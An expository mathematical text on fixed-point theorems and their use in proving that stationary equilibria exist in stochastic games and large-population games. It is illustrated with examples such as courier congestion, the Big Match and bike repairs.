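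A divisible population has the same effect even if nobody randomises. When the two districts are equally good, a continuous mass of couriers can split between them in any proportion, with each courier always choosing the same district. If there are 501 couriers and none of them randomises, they cannot split evenly, and the possible shares have gaps between them.

Convexity can also come from the payoffs. Park (2011), in *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory*, gives a version by Ky Fan in which players choose from compact convex sets and payoffs are continuous. Each player's payoff must also be quasiconcave in her own choice, meaning that the choices that earn her at least any given amount form a convex set. Her best responses are the choices that earn at least the maximum, so they form a convex set too. A firm that chooses a price can satisfy this condition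 without randomising.

### Berge's maximum theorem

The closed graph usually comes from a theorem in a 1959 book by the French mathematician Claude Berge. Suppose an agent in conditions x picks an action y from a set C(x) to maximise f(x, y). As Delatte (2022), in *Berge's maximum theorem*, states the result, if f is continuous and C is a continuous correspondence with nonempty compact values, then

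- the maximum value is a continuous function of x, and
- the set of maximising actions is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in x.

A correspondence is upper hemicontinuous if its values near a point x stay close to its value at x. It may therefore grow suddenly at a single point, as F does at ½, but it cannot suddenly shrink there. *The Theorem of the Maximum* (Torres, 2014) gives the example of a correspondence that equals [¼, ¾] everywhere except at ½, where it "implodes" to {½} and so fails to be upper hemicontinuous. *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria* (Wilkins, 2018) notes that when all actions lie in one compact set and the values are closed, upper hemicontinuity is equivalent to having a closed graph.

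In many games the set of available actions never changes, and a constant C is continuous. To see that the best responses then have a closed graph, suppose conditions xₙ converge to x, each yₙ is a best response to xₙ, and yₙ converges to y. For any other action z, f(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ f(xₙ, z). Since f is continuous, the inequality holds in the limit, so f(x, y) ≥ f(x, z) and y is a best response to x.

If the available actions vary, this argument can fail because z may not have been available before the limit. Suppose a courier needs €100 in cash for a permit to work at the airport, which pays better than the city. With any amount below €100, her best available choice is the city. At exactly €100 she can afford the permit, and the city is no longer a best response. Her payoffs are continuous, but the set of available actions grows suddenly at €100, so C is not continuous. The graph can also fail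 to be closed because payoffs jump, so models with congestion need an assumption about how delays vary with the population.

### Infinitely many dimensions

If agents choose from a continuum of prices, or have a continuum of possible states, no finite list of numbers can describe every distribution over those prices or states. An equilibrium is then a fixed point in an infinite-dimensional space, where a closed and bounded set need not be compact.

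A continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself may have no fixed point if the set is not compact. Suppose a firm's size can be any positive whole number, and every firm grows by one unit each year. If pₙ is the share of firms of size n, the distribution (p₁, p₂, p₃, …) becomes (0, p₁, p₂, …). The set of distributions is convex, and it is closed and bounded if the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences of their shares. The map is continuous, but it has no fixed point, because p₁ would have to be 0, p₂ would have to equal p₁, and so on, so the shares could not add up to 1. If firms stop growing at some maximum size, the set of distributions is compact, and the distribution with every firm at that size is a fixed point.

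Fan and Glicksberg each extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. The version in Glicksberg (1952) applies to a nonempty, compact and convex subset S of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. Every correspondence from S to itself with nonempty convex values and a closed graph has a fixed point. A topological vector space is one in which addition and multiplication by numbers are continuous. "Hausdorff" ensures that a sequence has at most one limit, and "locally convex" means that every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of it. Every space in which vectors have a length, or norm, satisfies both conditions.

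Glicksberg's proof reduces the problem to finitely many dimensions. Because S is compact, for any tolerance there are finitely many points in S such that every point of S is within the tolerance of at least one of them. Glicksberg restricts the problem to their convex hull, enlarges each set of responses by the tolerance and applies Kakutani's theorem. This yields a point within the tolerance of its own set of responses. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points have a limit point because S is compact, and the closed graph ensures that this limit point is an exact fixed point.

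Glicksberg used the theorem to prove that a game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. If actions are numbers between 0 and 1, such a strategy is a probability distribution on [0, 1]. In the proof, two distributions are close if continuous functions have nearly the same averages under both, so always choosing 1/n converges to always choosing 0 as n grows. With this notion of closeness, the set of distributions is compact.

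Schauder's theorem of 1930 is the earlier result for single-valued maps. Every continuous map from a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Banach space to itself has a fixed point. A Banach space is a normed vector space that is complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

For example, take all functions u from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose values at any two times differ by no more than the times do. These functions form a compact convex set if the distance between two of them is their largest difference. Let T map u to the function whose value at t is the integral of √u from 0 to t. T maps the set continuously into itself, so Schauder's theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is a function that starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to its own square root. Both u(t) = 0 and u(t) = t²/4 are fixed points.

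### Contractions and increasing maps

Banach's contraction theorem applies to a map T from a nonempty complete metric space X to itself. X need not be compact or convex. If there is a constant k < 1 such that the distance between T(x) and T(y) is at most k times the distance between x and y for all x and y in X, then T has exactly one fixed point. Repeatedly applying T converges to that point from any starting point, and after n steps the error is at most kⁿ/(1 − k) times the length of the first step.

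The function f(x) = 1 − x/2 on [0, 1] halves all distances. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and the distance to the fixed point ⅔ halves at each step. The contraction constant must be below one. The function f(x) = 1 − x preserves distances, and applying it repeatedly from 0.4 alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. The space must also be complete, because the map (1 + x)/2 halves distances but has no fixed point on [0, 1).

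The previous section used the contraction mapping theorem to solve the Bellman equation, with the discount factor as the contraction constant k. The theorem rarely applies to equilibrium itself, because a small change in conditions can change every agent's best response. For example, F maps shares of 0.49 and 0.51 to 1 and 0, which are fifty times as far apart, so F is not a contraction.

Tarski's fixed-point theorem, from *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955), uses order instead of distance and continuity. A complete lattice is a partially ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as [0, 1] with its usual order. A map f is increasing if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Tarski proved that every increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and that its fixed points form a complete lattice, so there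 is a least and a greatest fixed point.

To find the greatest fixed point, let u be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). Each such x satisfies x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound, and therefore u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is itself one of these x. Hence f(u) ≤ u, and so f(u) = u.

Suppose people choose between two messaging apps and prefer the one that most others use. Let x be the share on app A. If indifferent people choose A, the best-response map sends x to 0 when x is below ½ and to 1 otherwise. Like the couriers' map, it jumps at ½, but it jumps upwards and has fixed points at 0 and 1. Tarski also proved that a map from a closed interval to itself has a fixed point if it never jumps downwards, even if it is not increasing. This result also covers continuous functions. It does not apply to the couriers' map, because congestion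 makes a crowded action less attractive and so causes downward jumps.

A lattice must be complete for every increasing map on it to have a fixed point, as Davis (1955) proved in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*.

### Uniqueness and finding the fixed point

Only Banach's theorem guarantees both that the fixed point is unique and that iterating the map from any starting point converges to it. The theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani and Schauder allow many fixed points, since the identity map satisfies their conditions and fixes every point. Nash pointed out that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, but that this may not hold in other games.

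Even when a map has only one fixed point, applying the map repeatedly may lead away from it. For f(x) = 1 − x², starting at 0.6 gives 0.64, 0.590, 0.651 and 0.576, each further from the fixed point at 0.618 than the last. In one dimension, repeatedly halving the interval works instead. Since f(½) = ¾ is above ½, there is a fixed point between ½ and 1, and testing the midpoint of that interval narrows the range further. Kakutani's proof gives no comparable method in higher dimensions, because it relies on compactness, which guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists but doesn't identify it.

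With an increasing map, one can start from the lowest point and apply the map repeatedly. The values never fall, but if the map jumps at their limit, that limit may not be a fixed point. For example, let f(x) = ¼ + x/2 for x below ½ and f(x) = 1 from ½ on. Starting from 0, the values approach ½, although the only fixed point is 1. If the map is continuous, the limit is the least fixed point. *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) applies this approach to a class of discounted stochastic games in which higher actions by some players encourage higher actions by others. The procedure converges to the least stationary equilibrium when started from the lowest possible values, and to the greatest when started from the highest. If the two coincide, there is only one stationary equilibrium.

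## Stationary equilibrium with a finite number of players

When only two firms share a city, what one does today can change what both can earn tomorrow. Stochastic games model such situations. A finite discounted stochastic game has finitely many players, states and actions. At each stage, all players observe the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, listed as a. Player i then receives r_i(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability q(s′|s, a). She values a sequence of rewards x₁, x₂, x₃, … at x₁ + δ_i·x₂ + δ_i²·x₃ + …, where her discount factor δ_i is below one.

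A stationary equilibrium of such a game consists of one stationary strategy for each player, each a best response to the others even among strategies that depend on the whole history of states and actions. The players' rules stay the same while the state keeps changing, and there is no population distribution to hold constant.

### Shapley's theorem for two opposed players

Shapley's 1953 proof covers two-player games in which one player wins whatever the other loses. If they play only once, the minimax theorem gives the game a value v. The first player can randomise so that she wins at least v on average whatever her opponent does, and the opponent can randomise so that he loses at most v on average whatever she does.

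For example, Bob hides in the North or the South of a city and Ann searches one of the two. If she finds him, he pays her €1. If she finds him in the North, they also play again the next day. Otherwise the game ends. Both have a discount factor of ½. Let v be the value of the game to Ann. Finding Bob in the North is worth 1 + v/2 to her, because she gets €1 now and plays the same game again tomorrow.

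| | Bob in the North | Bob in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Ann searches North | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| Ann searches South | 0 | 1 |

Ann should search the North with the probability p that gives her the same expected payoff wherever Bob hides, so p(1 + v/2) = 1 − p. Both sides must also equal v. Eliminating p gives v = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is v ≈ 0.5616. Ann therefore searches the North with probability 0.438. Bob hides there with the same probability, since he loses more if he is found there.

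We can also find v by guessing a value for tomorrow's game, solving the matrix and using the result as the next guess. Starting from 0, this gives 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610 and 0.5615, which are the values of the game if it must stop after one, two, three or four days. With a fixed last day, Ann's best probability of searching the North depends on the time left. It is 0.5 on the last day, 0.444 with two days left and 0.439 with three. Without a last day, she faces the same problem each time they play, so she can always use 0.438. In *Classification and Basic Tools*, Sorin describes this as an advantage of discounting, because the discounted model is itself stationary.

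Shapley's proof does the same for any finite number of states. Take a list w that assigns a value to each state. For each state s, write down the matrix whose entry for the pair of actions (a, b) is

r(s, a, b) + δ·Σ_s′ q(s′|s, a, b)·w(s′),

and let the value of this matrix be the new value of s. This operation, now known as the Shapley operator, turns one list into another.

The operator is a contraction. If no entry of a matrix rises by more than D, its value rises by at most D, because the second player can keep his previous optimal strategy and his expected loss then rises by at most D. The same argument for the first player limits how far the value can fall. If two lists w differ by at most D in every state, the entries of the matrices differ by at most δD, and so do the new values. By Banach's theorem, the operator therefore leaves exactly one list unchanged. In the example, each step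 is guaranteed to at least halve the error. The error in fact shrinks about tenfold, because tomorrow's value matters only if both players choose the North, which happens 19% of the time.

It remains to show that this list gives the values of the infinite game. Suppose that in every state Ann plays an optimal strategy for that state's matrix. However Bob plays, even if he uses the history of the game, her expected reward at stage t plus δ times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state. Discounting and summing these inequalities, as in the proof for a single agent, shows that her expected discounted reward is at least the value of the starting state. By the same argument, Bob can prevent her from expecting more by playing an optimal strategy for each state's matrix. These strategies are therefore optimal and stationary, so they form a stationary equilibrium.

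In Shapley's model, the chance of stopping keeps the players' totals finite. Kalogiannis explains that if the game ends with probability at least s at every stage and no payment exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M/s.

### Any number of players

Shapley's operator requires each matrix to have a single value. With more than two players, or two whose interests are not directly opposed, a one-stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a small change in tomorrow's values can make some of them disappear. Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964, in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal, that a stationary equilibrium still exists. Both proofs apply a fixed-point theorem to the players' strategies.

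Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, starts by fixing a stationary strategy for every player. Consider player i. The others' action probabilities depend only on the state, so we can average over their actions to get her expected reward r̃_i(s, a) and the chances q̃_i(s′|s, a) of the next state when she takes action a. These do not change over time. She therefore faces an ordinary decision problem with the Bellman equation

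w_i(s) = max_a [ r̃_i(s, a) + δ_i·Σ_s′ q̃_i(s′|s, a)·w_i(s′) ].

Since δ_i is below one, the equation has exactly one solution, and some stationary strategy is optimal among all her strategies. If the others reacted to history, her problem would depend on history too, and this step would fail.

Her stationary best responses are the strategies that use only actions achieving the maximum in each state. They form a nonempty convex set, as the couriers' did. Let φ map each list of strategies to the set of all lists in which every player best responds to it. This set is also nonempty and convex.

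To apply Kakutani's theorem, we still need φ to have a closed graph, and for this the values w_i must vary continuously with the others' strategies. Suppose a change in those strategies alters the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by at most ε when we hold w_i fixed. Let D be the largest resulting change in any state's value. Part of D comes directly from the new strategies and is at most ε. The rest comes from the change in the next state's value, which the equation multiplies by δ_i, so

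D ≤ ε + δ_i·D, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1 − δ_i).

D shrinks to zero as ε does. An action that achieves the maximum at every point of a convergent sequence of strategies therefore also achieves it at the limit, so φ has a closed graph. By Kakutani's theorem, some list of strategies belongs to its own set of best responses, and this list is a stationary equilibrium.

The game of hide-and-seek shows why the proof needs continuous values but not continuous best responses. If Bob hides in the North with probability b every day, always searching the South is worth 1 − b to Ann, and always searching the North is worth b/(1 − b/2). Her best response jumps from South to North at b ≈ 0.438, where every mixture is optimal. Both strategies are worth 0.5616 to her at that point, so her value is continuous there.

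Discounting makes the solution of the Bellman equation unique and bounds how much the solution can change. The bound ε/(1 − δ_i) grows as players become more patient, but it is finite for every δ_i below one. The players need not share a discount factor. Fink points out that the proof still works if players must choose from a closed convex set of strategies, for example if each must use every action at least 1% of the time.

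Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allows infinitely many actions, as long as the action sets are compact and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous. This requires Fan and Glicksberg's theorem instead of Kakutani's. He looks for a fixed point in values and strategies together, rather than solving each player's Bellman equation first. His map takes lists of values and strategies, computes the most each player could earn if the next state had the given values, and returns these maximum earnings as the new values, along with the strategies that achieve them. At a fixed point, the values solve the Bellman equations and the strategies are optimal. Takahashi's games have a positive chance of stopping, which plays the same role as a discount factor.

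If the actions are finite, Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that a stationary equilibrium exists. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, uses a continuous map that adds to each action's probability the player's gain, if any, from taking that action once and then returning to her usual strategy. The map then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose some action offers a gain in some state. The player's current value is an average over the actions she uses, so at least one of them does no better than this average. Rescaling would lower that action's probability, so the strategies would not be a fixed point. At a fixed point, then, no single change of action helps, so the Bellman equation holds and no strategy of any kind does better.

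None of these proofs guarantees an equilibrium without randomisation. If two players have opposed interests and only one of them has a choice in each state, both have optimal strategies that use a single action per state. This can fail when their interests are not opposed. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, cite a two-player example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each player controls one state and has two actions there, and the only stationary equilibrium is randomised.

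### Long-run averages and the Big Match

If players care about their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, even with two players and very few states. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* describes it as a guessing game. Each day Ann hides one or two pebbles in her hand and Bob guesses how many. For simplicity, let Ann score 1 if Bob is wrong and 0 if he is right. The first time Ann hides one pebble, both players must repeat that day's choices forever.

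Bob can hold Ann to an average of ½ by tossing a fair coin every day. But no stationary strategy guarantees Ann more than 0. If she hides one pebble with positive probability each day, Bob can always guess "one". Sooner or later she hides one pebble, he is right, and she scores 0 from then on. If she never hides one pebble, he can always guess "two", and she never scores.

The two players have no equilibrium in stationary strategies either. If x is positive, Bob's best stationary response is to always guess "one". This leaves Ann with an average of 0, so she would do better by always hiding two pebbles. If x is zero, Bob should always guess "two", and Ann would do better by hiding one pebble immediately.

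Continuity is the premise that fails. The table shows what Ann earns if Bob always guesses "one". For comparison, we multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a score of 1 every day is worth 1.

| Probability x of hiding one pebble | Discounted, δ = 0.99 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When x is small, Ann probably scores for a long time before the choices freeze, and discounting gives the days after that little weight. The long-run average does not depend on any finite number of days, so it jumps from 0 to 1 when x reaches zero. Bob's best responses therefore do not have a closed graph. He should always guess "one" for x = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but not at the limit x = 0.

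For every discount factor below one, the Big Match has a stationary equilibrium and a value of ½. Ann's optimal strategy is to hide one pebble with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), about 0.0099 at δ = 0.99. This probability goes to zero as δ approaches one, but never hiding one pebble guarantees her nothing. Sorin notes that, in general, the limit of optimal strategies need not be optimal.

Ann can still guarantee almost ½ on average if she uses her memory. Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, presents a strategy that Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968. Ann picks a whole number M and keeps track of m, the number of times Bob has guessed "one" minus the number of times he has guessed "two". Each day she hides one pebble with probability 1/(m + M + 1)². If Bob has mostly guessed "one", she has been scoring well, so she rarely takes the irreversible step. If he has mostly guessed "two",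 she has been scoring badly, so she is more likely to hide one pebble, which wins if he guesses "two" again. Over T days her expected average is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). With M = 9 this is 0.45 − 4.5/T. A larger M can bring the guarantee closer to ½, but only over more days.

A strategy that depends only on the date, or only on a finite memory, is worthless to Ann. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* proves that a strategy that uses both is enough. More generally, *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a value without discounting. In the strategy that Renault describes, a player acts at each stage as if she were discounting, but becomes more patient after high rewards and less patient after low ones.

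Rogers in 1969 and Sobel in 1971 proved that stationary equilibria do exist for long-run average rewards in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. The Big Match is not irreducible, because one of Ann's choices fixes everything that follows.

### Uncountably many states

Fink's proof also covers a countably infinite set of states if rewards are bounded. With a continuum of states, such as all possible prices or stock levels, a stationary strategy is a function on an uncountable set. The usual way to make the set of such strategies compact is to treat two of them as close if their averages over ranges of states are close. However, these averages can fail to show how players coordinate their actions from state to state.

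Suppose two firms want to be in the same district, and each day both see a random number between 0 and 1, which is the state. Under their nth pair of strategies, both go North if the nth binary digit of the number is 0 and South if it is 1, so they always meet. As n grows, even a very short interval contains almost equal shares of numbers with 0 and with 1 in the nth place. Each firm's strategy therefore converges to going North with probability ½ in every state. Under these limit strategies the firms randomize independently and meet only half the time, so their payoffs are not continuous in their strategies and the closed-graph argument fails.

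Nowak and Raghavan (1992) restored existence by adding a public signal. Before acting, all players observe a random draw that has no effect on rewards or transitions, and their strategies may depend on it as well as on the state. In the example, the firms could go North together on heads and South together on tails. Every discounted game with such a signal has a stationary equilibrium if its rewards and transitions satisfy continuity conditions.

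It was unclear whether the signal was necessary until Levy (2013) published two discounted games with finitely many players and actions, a continuum of states and, he argued, no stationary equilibrium. In the first, the current state and actions determine the next state with certainty, and not even an approximate stationary equilibrium exists. The second was meant to satisfy absolute continuity, a common assumption that if a set of states has probability zero under one fixed distribution, the next state has probability zero of being in that set, whatever the players do. McLennan found that the second example was wrong. Levy and McLennan (2015) explain the error in a corrigendum and give a new example by Levy, which shows that absolute continuity does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

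The condition is not necessary for a stationary equilibrium either. Balbus and colleagues prove existence, without a public signal, for a class of games that can violate it. In one of their examples, two partners decide each period whether to put in effort or quit, after seeing how much each would gain from effort. When one partner puts in effort, effort becomes more attractive to the other and the partnership is more likely to survive. The method of increasing maps therefore applies, and it does not require a closed graph.

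He and Sun (2017) gave a condition that covers several earlier results, including the one with public signals. Roughly, the state must include a continuously varying detail whose distribution, given the rest of the state, does not depend on the previous state or actions. Players can use this detail as a public coin flip, even if it also affects their rewards. A market with new random demand shocks each month could satisfy the condition, but one fully determined by last month's state and actions would not.

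Applied researchers can avoid the problem by rounding prices or stocks to a finite grid, where the theorem of Fink and Takahashi guarantees a stationary equilibrium of the rounded game. As the grid gets finer, these equilibria need not approach a stationary equilibrium of the original game. In Levy's games they cannot, because the original game has no stationary equilibrium.

### Why select stationary equilibria?

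Even when a stationary equilibrium exists, it may be one of many equilibria. Suppose two delivery firms decide each day whether to send half or all of their riders into a crowded district. If both send half, each earns €3,000. If one sends everyone and the other sends half, the first earns €4,000 and the second earns nothing. If both send everyone, long queues reduce each firm's earnings to €1,000. The game has only one state, so a stationary strategy is the same every day. The only stationary equilibrium is for both to send everyone, because a firm earns €1,000 more by sending everyone than by sending half, whatever the other firm does.

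If the firms can react to the past, they can do much better. Suppose each sends half its riders until either firm sends everyone, after which both send everyone forever. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains €1,000 once and then loses €2,000 on every later day. Breaking it is not worthwhile if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so the arrangement is an equilibrium for any discount factor δ of at least ⅓. Very patient firms could also sustain an unequal arrangement in which one alternates between sending everyone and sending half, while the other always sends half, with daily averages close to €3,500 and €1,500.

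The folk theorem generalises this example. In a repeated game with sufficiently patient players, any achievable average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her. The strongest versions, which require threats of punishment to be credible, need a further condition when there are more than two players. So players need not use a stationary equilibrium just because one exists, and in the example both firms have good reason to look for a different equilibrium.

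Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, defend stationary strategies as mathematically tractable and closer to how people behave, though they cite earlier work for the second claim and do not test it. Tractability is a reason to study these equilibria but not evidence that they occur. A better argument for them is that the folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. The economist Franklin Fisher concluded from the theorem that we cannot predict what a few large firms will do from costs and demand alone, and that a theory must also account for their context. Restricting attention to stationary strategies narrows the predictions, but it does so by assuming that history matters only through the state.

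How much this assumption excludes depends on what the state includes. If the state records whether either firm has ever sent everyone, the firms' cooperative strategies depend only on the state, so they are stationary. The usual convention is to include only facts that directly affect future rewards or transitions, which rules out a record of past conduct. Two patient firms that watch each other closely need that record to cooperate, so a prediction that leaves it out may be badly wrong. The convention is much easier to defend if players cannot see what others did, or if nobody would respond to a single player's deviation.

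## Stationary equilibrium in a very large population

In a large anonymous population, nobody responds to any one agent's actions. If the distribution of agents over states never changes, an agent can choose her strategy once and then act only on her own state.

Suppose each courier in a large city has a bike that is either good or worn. A good bike becomes worn with probability 0.2 each week. A courier with a worn bike can keep riding it or pay €90 for a repair that makes it good from the next week on. Couriers with good bikes can take express orders, which bring each of them an extra €56 × (1 − g) a week, where g is the share of couriers with good bikes. This extra income falls as g rises because each of them gets fewer express orders. All couriers value a euro next week at €0.90 now.

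### The two conditions

Let μ(s) be the share of agents in state s, and let σ(a|s) be the probability that an agent in state s takes action a. She receives r(s, a, μ) and moves to state s′ with probability q(s′|s, a, μ). The strategy σ and the distribution μ form a stationary equilibrium if they satisfy

- **optimality:** if the distribution stays at μ forever, no strategy earns more than σ from any starting state, even one that depends on the date or on the agent's past; and
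- **consistency:** if everyone uses σ, the distribution μ reproduces itself, so μ(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ(s)·σ(a|s)·q(s′|s, a, μ) for every state s′.

Suppose first that couriers with worn bikes are indifferent between repairing them and not. Never repairing brings no extra income, so a worn bike has an extra value of zero. A repair costs €90 and gives the courier a good bike a week later, so with a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a good bike must be worth €100. A good bike earns this week's premium P and is still good next week with probability 0.8, so 100 = P + 0.9 × 0.8 × 100. This gives P = €28 and g = ½. Each week 10% of all bikes wear out, so g stays at ½ only if one fifth of the couriers with worn bikes repair them.

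No other share can be an equilibrium. If g were below ½, every courier with a worn bike would repair it, and the share of good bikes would settle at 5/6. If g were above ½, nobody would pay for repairs and the share would fall to zero.

Jovanovic and Rosenthal's existence theorem covers equilibria of this kind. The name comes from Hopenhayn's *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (1992), which uses the concept to study a competitive industry in which firms enter, grow, shrink and close. In that industry, consistency means that new and growing firms replace those that leave each size class.

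### Markov perfect equilibrium

With finitely many players, the usual concept is Markov perfect equilibrium. Each player's action may depend on every player's current state, and her strategy must be optimal from every combination of states. The stationary equilibria that Fink and Takahashi proved to exist are Markov perfect if the state of the game lists every player's state.

Adlakha and colleagues call strategies that track the population "cognizant" and those that depend only on a player's own state "oblivious". In a fleet of 500 couriers, a cognizant strategy must specify what to do with a worn bike for each of the 500 possible numbers of good bikes among the others, while an oblivious strategy specifies a single repair probability. If bikes could be in ten conditions instead of two, a cognizant strategy would have to cover about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible distributions of the other 499 couriers.

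When a continuous mass of agents is in a stationary equilibrium, the population distribution stays constant, so an agent gains nothing by tracking it. With 500 couriers, the share of good bikes fluctuates, and a courier could earn slightly more by timing her repairs. A stationary equilibrium of the continuous model is therefore usually only an approximate equilibrium of the finite game.

### An existence proof with finitely many states

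Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021) give a short proof in *Dynamic population games* that a stationary equilibrium exists in games with finitely many states and actions. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the distribution and with the strategy that others use. Agents may also differ in permanent ways, such as how much they discount.

Start with any strategy σ and distribution μ, whether or not they are in equilibrium. Let V(s) be what an agent in state s would earn if she used σ forever and μ never changed. These values solve one linear equation per state. Because the discount factor δ is below one, there is exactly one solution, and it varies continuously with σ and μ. If the agent takes action a once and then returns to σ, she earns

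Q(s, a) = r(s, a, μ) + δ·Σ_s′ q(s′|s, a, μ)·V(s′).

We now assign to (σ, μ) every pair (σ′, μ′) such that σ′ uses only actions with the highest Q(s, a) in each state, and μ′ is the distribution one period later if everyone uses σ. If couriers with worn bikes repair them with probability ρ, next week's share of good bikes is 0.8g + ρ(1 − g).

This correspondence meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The possible strategies and distributions form a compact convex set. The set of responses to each pair (σ, μ) is nonempty because at least one of the finitely many actions is best. It is convex because any mixture of the best actions is allowed and there is only one μ′. The correspondence has a closed graph because Q and μ′ are continuous. Some pair (σ, μ) therefore belongs to its own set of responses.

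At this fixed point, μ stays constant over time and no agent can gain by changing a single action. The values V then satisfy the Bellman equation, so no agent can do better with any other strategy.

Elokda and colleagues also construct a one-shot game with the same equilibria. Each state has a group of players who choose actions, with payoffs given by Q. Another group chooses among the states, and the payoff from a state is its net inflow of agents. If any net inflow were not zero, some players in this last group would have chosen a state that is losing agents and would prefer one that is gaining them. In equilibrium every net inflow is therefore zero, which is the consistency condition.

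*A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015) applies Fan and Glicksberg's version of the theorem to the same pairs of strategies and distributions. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, proves that an equilibrium exists when agents distrust their model. These agents consider a set of possible transition laws and choose the strategy that does best in the worst case. An equilibrium now consists of a distribution, a strategy and a worst-case law. Wang assumes that the states and actions are finite in number, and that the sets of possible laws are convex, compact and vary continuously with the distribution. The distribution must reproduce itself under the worst-case law, so the actual distribution may change if the agents are too pessimistic and the true law is different.

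### Frequencies of states and actions

Another kind of proof maps each distribution directly to the long-run distributions that optimal strategies would produce. This removes strategies from the fixed-point problem but makes convexity harder to show, because averaging two strategies does not average their long-run distributions. The table gives the long-run share of couriers in each situation.

| | Good bike | Worn, repairing | Worn, not repairing |
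|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Never repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of these two rows | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Repair with probability ½ | 5/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

Repairing with probability ½ leads to far more good bikes than the average of the two extremes, since a repaired bike stays good for five weeks on average. Repairing with probability 1/7 does produce the average, because in that row 7/12 of all couriers have worn bikes and 1/12 of all couriers repair them.

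In general, let z(s, a) = μ′(s)·σ(a|s) be the long-run frequency with which agents are in state s and take action a. If we hold the conditions μ fixed, z must satisfy

Σ_a z(s′, a) = Σ_s Σ_a z(s, a)·q(s′|s, a, μ) for every state s′.

The frequencies must also be nonnegative, sum to one, and be zero for any action that is not optimal in its state. These requirements are linear in z, so if two lists of frequencies satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too. Adding up the frequencies in each state gives the distribution μ′, so the possible distributions also form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then gives a distribution that belongs to its own set of responses. Dividing z(s, a) by μ(s) recovers the strategy in every occupied state, and in a state that nobody occupies, the strategy can use any optimal action.

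*Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (Neumann, 2019) uses this substitution in a continuous-time model where agents change state at random moments. The map in its proof selects the frequencies with the highest total reward, which is correct for agents who care about long-run averages but not for agents who discount. For the couriers, it would give an equilibrium at a premium of €18, where about 68% of bikes are good. At that premium, a good bike is worth only about €64 to a courier who discounts, so she would not pay €90 for a repair. The theorem is correct, and restricting z to actions that achieve the maximum in the Bellman equation fixes the proof.

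The proof cannot avoid ties by assuming that agents always have a unique best response. Neumann points out that the set of distributions for which a given deterministic strategy is optimal is closed. Together these sets cover all possible distributions, so if at least two of them are nonempty, some two must overlap. In the courier example, the sets meet at g = ½.

Jovanovic and Rosenthal defined equilibrium directly in terms of a joint distribution over states and actions. Elokda and colleagues consider this less natural because it describes what the population does rather than how an individual behaves. However, averages are easiest to take in this form.

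### When states have no upper limit

If a firm's quality, experience or size can grow without limit, firms may want to keep growing. If they do, no distribution of firms stays the same from one period to the next, as in the earlier example of ever-growing firms. Adlakha and colleagues give conditions that rule this out.

In one of their examples, firms invest to raise the quality level x of their products. An investment may fail, and quality sometimes falls by a level on its own. A firm's profit before investment costs is proportional to (x + 1)^θ divided by the average of (x + 1)^θ over all firms, where θ measures how much consumers care about quality. The table shows how much (x + 1)^θ rises with one more level of quality.

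| θ | From level 0 to 1 | From level 99 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 201 |

If θ is below one, the gain from another level of quality shrinks towards zero as quality rises. Discounting limits the present value of later gains, so at very high quality they are not worth the cost of investment. The firm then invests little and its quality tends to fall. Adlakha and colleagues prove that a stationary equilibrium exists in this case.

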